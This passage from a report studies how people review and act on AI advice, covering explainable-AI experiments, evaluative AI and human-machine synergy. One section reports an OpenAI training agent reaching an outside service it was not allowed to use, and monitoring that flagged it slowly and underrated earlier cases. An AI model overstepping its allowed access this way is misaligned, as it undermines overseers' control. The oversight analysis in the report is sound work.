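Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has a weight of advice of 0.6. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

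Showing several analyses lowered the weight of advice on an extreme result by about 0.28, and participants' final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent over two minutes longer on the display and found the task more mentally demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three improved results only modestly further.

An agent doesn't always pick the most extreme of nine results, and seeing the alternatives would probably help less if it had picked a typical one. The researchers also excluded some outliers, which they hadn't planned to do. Neither choice affects the finding that only six participants suggested a specific alternative, such as another statistical model or another factor to control for, when asked what they would do next. People who see only the agent's own analysis rarely think of alternatives.

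Participants moved towards the middle, but they also stayed surprisingly certain. The range of answers they considered plausible was barely wider than after a single analysis, even though the analyses disagreed about the direction of the effect, which shows how little the data had settled.

### More than two hours from review to stop

An operator can respond slowly even with an accurate warning and a trace to read. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service it was not supposed to use. The Romanian news agency Mediafax gives the timeline from OpenAI's report.

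| Approximate time after the agent reached the service | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The monitoring system flags the incident |
| 18 minutes | A human reviewer starts to examine it |
| 2.5 hours | OpenAI stops the run |

Detection took only 15 minutes, about a tenth of the total, while more than two hours passed between the start of the review and the stop. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening and paused training again.

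OpenAI's review also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the monitoring system had rated some of them less severe than the company expected. Some alerts had been easy to misread. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that it had failed to reach the outside, even though its requests had gone out. An agent can fail at its task and still affect the world, so a reviewer who wants to know what changed has to check where the requests went as well as what came back.

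## Experiments on whether explained advice improves decisions

A tool such as AgentGUI can help a reviewer find facts in an agent's trace, but the reviewer may still make the same decision as before. An experiment can test whether explanations improve decisions only if some of the advice is wrong and a comparison group gets no explanations, and few experiments meet both conditions.

### What an explanation has to change

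Suppose a system gives an operator 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 80 right decisions. To do better, the operator has to reject some of the 20 wrong ones and find the right action instead, and do this more often than they reject right ones.

Let a be the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, r the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects, and k the share of those rejections after which the operator picks the right action. If each case has only one right action, then

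score = 80a + 20rk.

This is above 80 only if rk > 4(1 − a). Right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so an operator who rejects 5% of the right ones has to correct more than 20% of the wrong ones. The table shows invented results for one operator.

| What the operator gets | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | Wrong ones corrected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
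| Advice alone | 76 | 6 | 6 | 82 |
| An explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 80 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 76 | 12 | 10 | 86 |
| The same, but with no hint of a better action | 76 | 12 | 3 | 79 |
| An explanation that makes all advice look doubtful | 64 | 16 | 14 | 78 |

The explanation has to beat 82, the operator's score with advice alone. On the 80 right recommendations it can add at most four points, by persuading the operator to accept the four that he or she would have rejected. On the 20 wrong ones it can add up to 14, so most of the possible benefit comes from helping the operator catch and correct errors. (The sum treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't.)

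### A robot teammate in Minecraft

Rohan Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments in the building game Minecraft for *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. A person built a house from 89 pieces while a robot gathered materials and made tools. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a short status text such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the trees with the active branch highlighted. The explanations were faithful because the robot used these same trees to act.

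In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them with SAGAT questions, three for each level of situation awareness. The table compares the results with those for no explanation.

| Level of awareness | Status text | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
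| Comprehension | Higher | Higher, and above status text |
| Projection | No significant difference | Higher |

Participants could always see both players' screens, which is probably why explanations did not improve perception. Some of the comprehension questions asked which facts the robot used, such as whether it considered the amount of wood in the chest. The trees display those facts, so people who had just seen the trees had an advantage.

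The second experiment measured how quickly 30 people finished the house with the robot's help. They were 18 to 23 years old and had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Everyone first built the house alone, then once with each display. The solo times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status text than with either the trees or no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing. Based on calculations from the published test statistics, the type of explanation accounts for about 30% of the otherwise unexplained variation in novices' times, and whether an explanation was shown accounts for about 12% in experts' times.

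The researchers suspect that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it only took up their time. That is plausible, but they split the participants after seeing the data, and the groups of 13 and 17 were small. Researchers need to replicate the finding with groups defined beforehand.

Overall, participants rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its trees, although the trees made neither group faster. The robot was always cooperative, however, and the trees might have been worth the time if people had needed to spot a fault.

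### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, studied a decision closer to an operator's job. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first- and second-choice plan, and the participant decided what to order. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. The lowest showed the basic plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

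Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. The two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which tested displays built on the same three-level approach, also found that transparency could improve performance without adding to workload. In these studies, trust rose only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

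This is the most encouraging result of the four experiments, and the set-up helps explain it. The second plan gave participants a specific alternative if the first looked wrong, which should raise k in the formula above. The more transparent displays also contained more information about the plans themselves, so participants may have chosen better because they had a forecast of each plan's outcome, whether or not they understood why the agent preferred one.

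### Advice for a taxi driver

In a game by Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, the player drives a taxi around a map of 20 × 20 squares. Dropping off a passenger earns 10 points, and each step without a passenger costs 1. An agent predicts how many people will want a taxi in each square and recommends the next move. The ADESSE explanation has three parts:

- a list of the facts that contributed most to the predicted demand at a chosen place, such as recent requests or the weather;
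- a coloured map that scores each square by demand;
- an arrow in every square for the move the agent would recommend there, darker where the best and worst moves differ more in expected reward.

The score for a square with at least one available taxi is

0.75 × (expected requests / available taxis) + 0.25 × (expected requests / average requests per square).

A square with six expected requests and three taxis, on a map that averages two requests per square, scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25.

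Twenty-eight people played 12 steps with ADESSE and 12 with explanations from LIME, a standard method that estimates how much each input influenced the advice. LIME produced five separate maps per step.

| Measure | LIME | ADESSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose a move (probably seconds) | 52.8 | 38.8 | 0.007 |
| Total reward | 90.2 | 98.2 | 0.080 |

Players chose 27% faster with ADESSE. This was a medium-sized effect, about 0.55 standard deviations of the differences between each player's two times. Their reward was 9% higher, but that difference wasn't statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Players also rated ADESSE higher on all seven satisfaction questions.

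The study doesn't show that explained advice beats unexplained advice, because nobody played without explanations. Schleibaum and colleagues had expected the five LIME maps to overwhelm people, so part of the time saved may be time not spent reading them. The demand map is also useful without the agent's advice, since a player could use it to head for a square with many passengers and few taxis.

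### Doctors choosing doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, included advice without an explanation. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors simulated prescribing decisions for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor completed four practice cases and then 12 more, drawn from 24 patients.

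For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, an AI system's recommended doses, or those recommendations with an explanation. The table shows how far the average dose moved, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed for the same patients with the data alone.

| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
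|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so they may not have spent much time on the explanations. On average they rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. This is another reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped.

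The type of explanation may be to blame. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a dose for each. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group. That helps explain why the AI put the patient in that group, but not why the recommended dose would work. Several doctors also found the listed measurements medically implausible.

Sepsis treatment has no agreed best dose, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how much the advice changed the doses doctors prescribed, rather than whether those doses were correct. A system that recommended harmful doses could have produced the same changes.

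### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the studies used different baselines. The ADESSE study compared its explanation with a more cumbersome one, while the study of doctors compared an explanation with a bare recommendation that already influenced them. The second comparison is a harder test, and it is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to add explanations to an existing system.

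The tasks also made different demands on attention. In Minecraft, success was measured by time, and reading took time away from building. In the taxi game, nothing happened until the player chose a move. Expertise can also matter, because an explanation is less useful to someone who can already predict the agent. But in Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors' years of experience had almost no relation to how closely they followed the AI.

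People also need a way to check the advice. A taxi player could compare the recommended move with the demand map, and an operator of unmanned vehicles could compare two plans. The doctors had the patient's data, but the explanation did not connect those data to the dose.

The quality of the advice limits what any of these experiments can show. Paleja and colleagues' robot had no faults to find, and Nagendran and colleagues had no agreed best dose to judge decisions against. Experimenters can avoid the second problem by using doses that most doctors would call dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin and its medical data, then gave a prescription to an experimenter who played the nurse. When the researchers piloted the cases on other doctors, 93% of ratings agreed on which recommendations were safe.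 *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in such a simulation changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Like Rajhans's count of changed decisions, this total can include changes for the worse.

### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, thinks the problem starts with giving people a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to them. A conventional ship assistant would recommend a turn to starboard and justify it, while an evaluative one would show the officer the evidence for and against any manoeuvre the officer picked, including one the officer had already thought of.

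An obvious objection to evaluative AI is that it takes more effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation, and suggests evaluative AI for important decisions by experts who have time to explore. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. Evaluative AI would also be a poor fit for Waymo's remote staff, who answer in seconds.

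Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They calculated the weight of evidence that a fact x gives to an option h:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

A positive weight supports the option, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of the others. Excellent construction has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, for a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses are very old, compared with 40% of the others, being very old has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. If the two facts are independent, a very old house with excellent construction has a total weight of −0.3, which is slight evidence against a high price.

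One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the model's answer. The model was wrong on half of the 12 questions.

| Measure | Answer with its evidence | That evidence alone | Evidence on all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
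| Chose another answer when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. Showing evidence on all options led to significantly better scores than the other two displays, though the improvement was small. It also took no extra time, which counts against the objection, at least for a task with three options and six facts. But people still followed misleading evidence. In a smaller follow-up, everyone in the group shown evidence on all options got one house wrong because the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price.

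Evidence on all options looks less favourable when the advice is better. Suppose people behaved the same way with a model that was right 80 times in 100. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all options would lose 80 × (24.4% − 17.8%) = 5.3 right answers, because people would depart from good advice more often. It would gain at most 20 × (73.9% − 53.3%) = 4.1, if every extra rejection of bad advice led to the right answer. On that assumption, the two formats would break even with a model that was right about 76% of the time. People who met fewer errors might well behave differently, but a format that encourages independence is most valuable when the advice is often wrong.

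Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, also gave people evidence for and against their options and found no significant improvement in their decisions.

Another experiment, run in late 2025, tested other ways to leave doctors more freedom. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. Each judged four to six difficult cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments, including one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment beforehand, which gave the researchers a standard for judging the doctors' choices that Nagendran and colleagues had lacked. The AI's recommendations had done better than doctors' actual decisions in an analysis of 6,928 past patients, but that advantage had disappeared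 in several types of complex case.

| What the AI showed | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No advice format differed significantly from giving no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077), and it did significantly better than the list of options to avoid. This is surprising because the recommendations were poor and the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from them.

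Physicians given a poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the suggested fluids with a different use of vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. Physicians did this in 39% of cases, compared with 26% without advice, although the difference could be due to chance. Neighbouring treatments were the best choice much more often than more distant ones. Counting only acceptances and rejections therefore misses some of the benefit of advice, because a wrong recommendation can still lead someone to the right action.

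Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose the AI's exact treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% when they couldn't see it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

These results show that offering more options doesn't by itself lead to better decisions. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The results don't refute Miller, because the lists of options came without arguments for and against each one.

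### When a person and a machine do better together

A person who uses advice well may still do worse than the machine alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out when a person advised by a machine does better than either would alone, which they call synergy. They compare the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the person's final answer on questions with two possible answers.

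A person and a machine achieve synergy when their combination beats both the person alone and the machine alone. If the person never abandons an answer that both agree on, only disagreements affect whether this happens. The combination then beats the machine if the person rightly keeps their own answer more often than they wrongly keep it, and it beats the person alone if they rightly switch to the machine's answer more often than they wrongly switch.

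In the example of 100 recommendations, suppose each case has two possible answers, the operator alone would get 70 right, and the operator's errors are unrelated to the system's. Both would be right in 56 cases, only the system in 24, only the operator in 14, and neither in 6. An operator who keeps 12 of the 14 right answers and switches to the system's answer in 15 of the 24 cases scores 56 + 12 + 15 = 83. That beats the system's 80 because the operator was right to reject its advice in 12 cases and wrong to reject it in 9. An operator who chose correctly in every disagreement would score 94. If the operator and the system tended to make the same mistakes, there would be less to gain from combining their answers.

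Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Five of the AI systems were simulated.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly kept own answer | Wrongly kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
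| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Advice improved the doctors' accuracy every time, but the doctors and AI together were more accurate than the AI alone in only the last three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

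The counts suggest a different explanation, which is that doctors in those four datasets lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a right answer against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only 16% to 41% of the time. In the study of growths in the colon, doctors gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one much more often, in 36% of such cases, but they also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 77% of the time.

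An explanation would therefore have needed to serve a different purpose in each hospital task. Doctors reading knee scans mainly needed help recognising when the AI was right, while those looking for growths in the colon also needed help to avoid following its mistakes.
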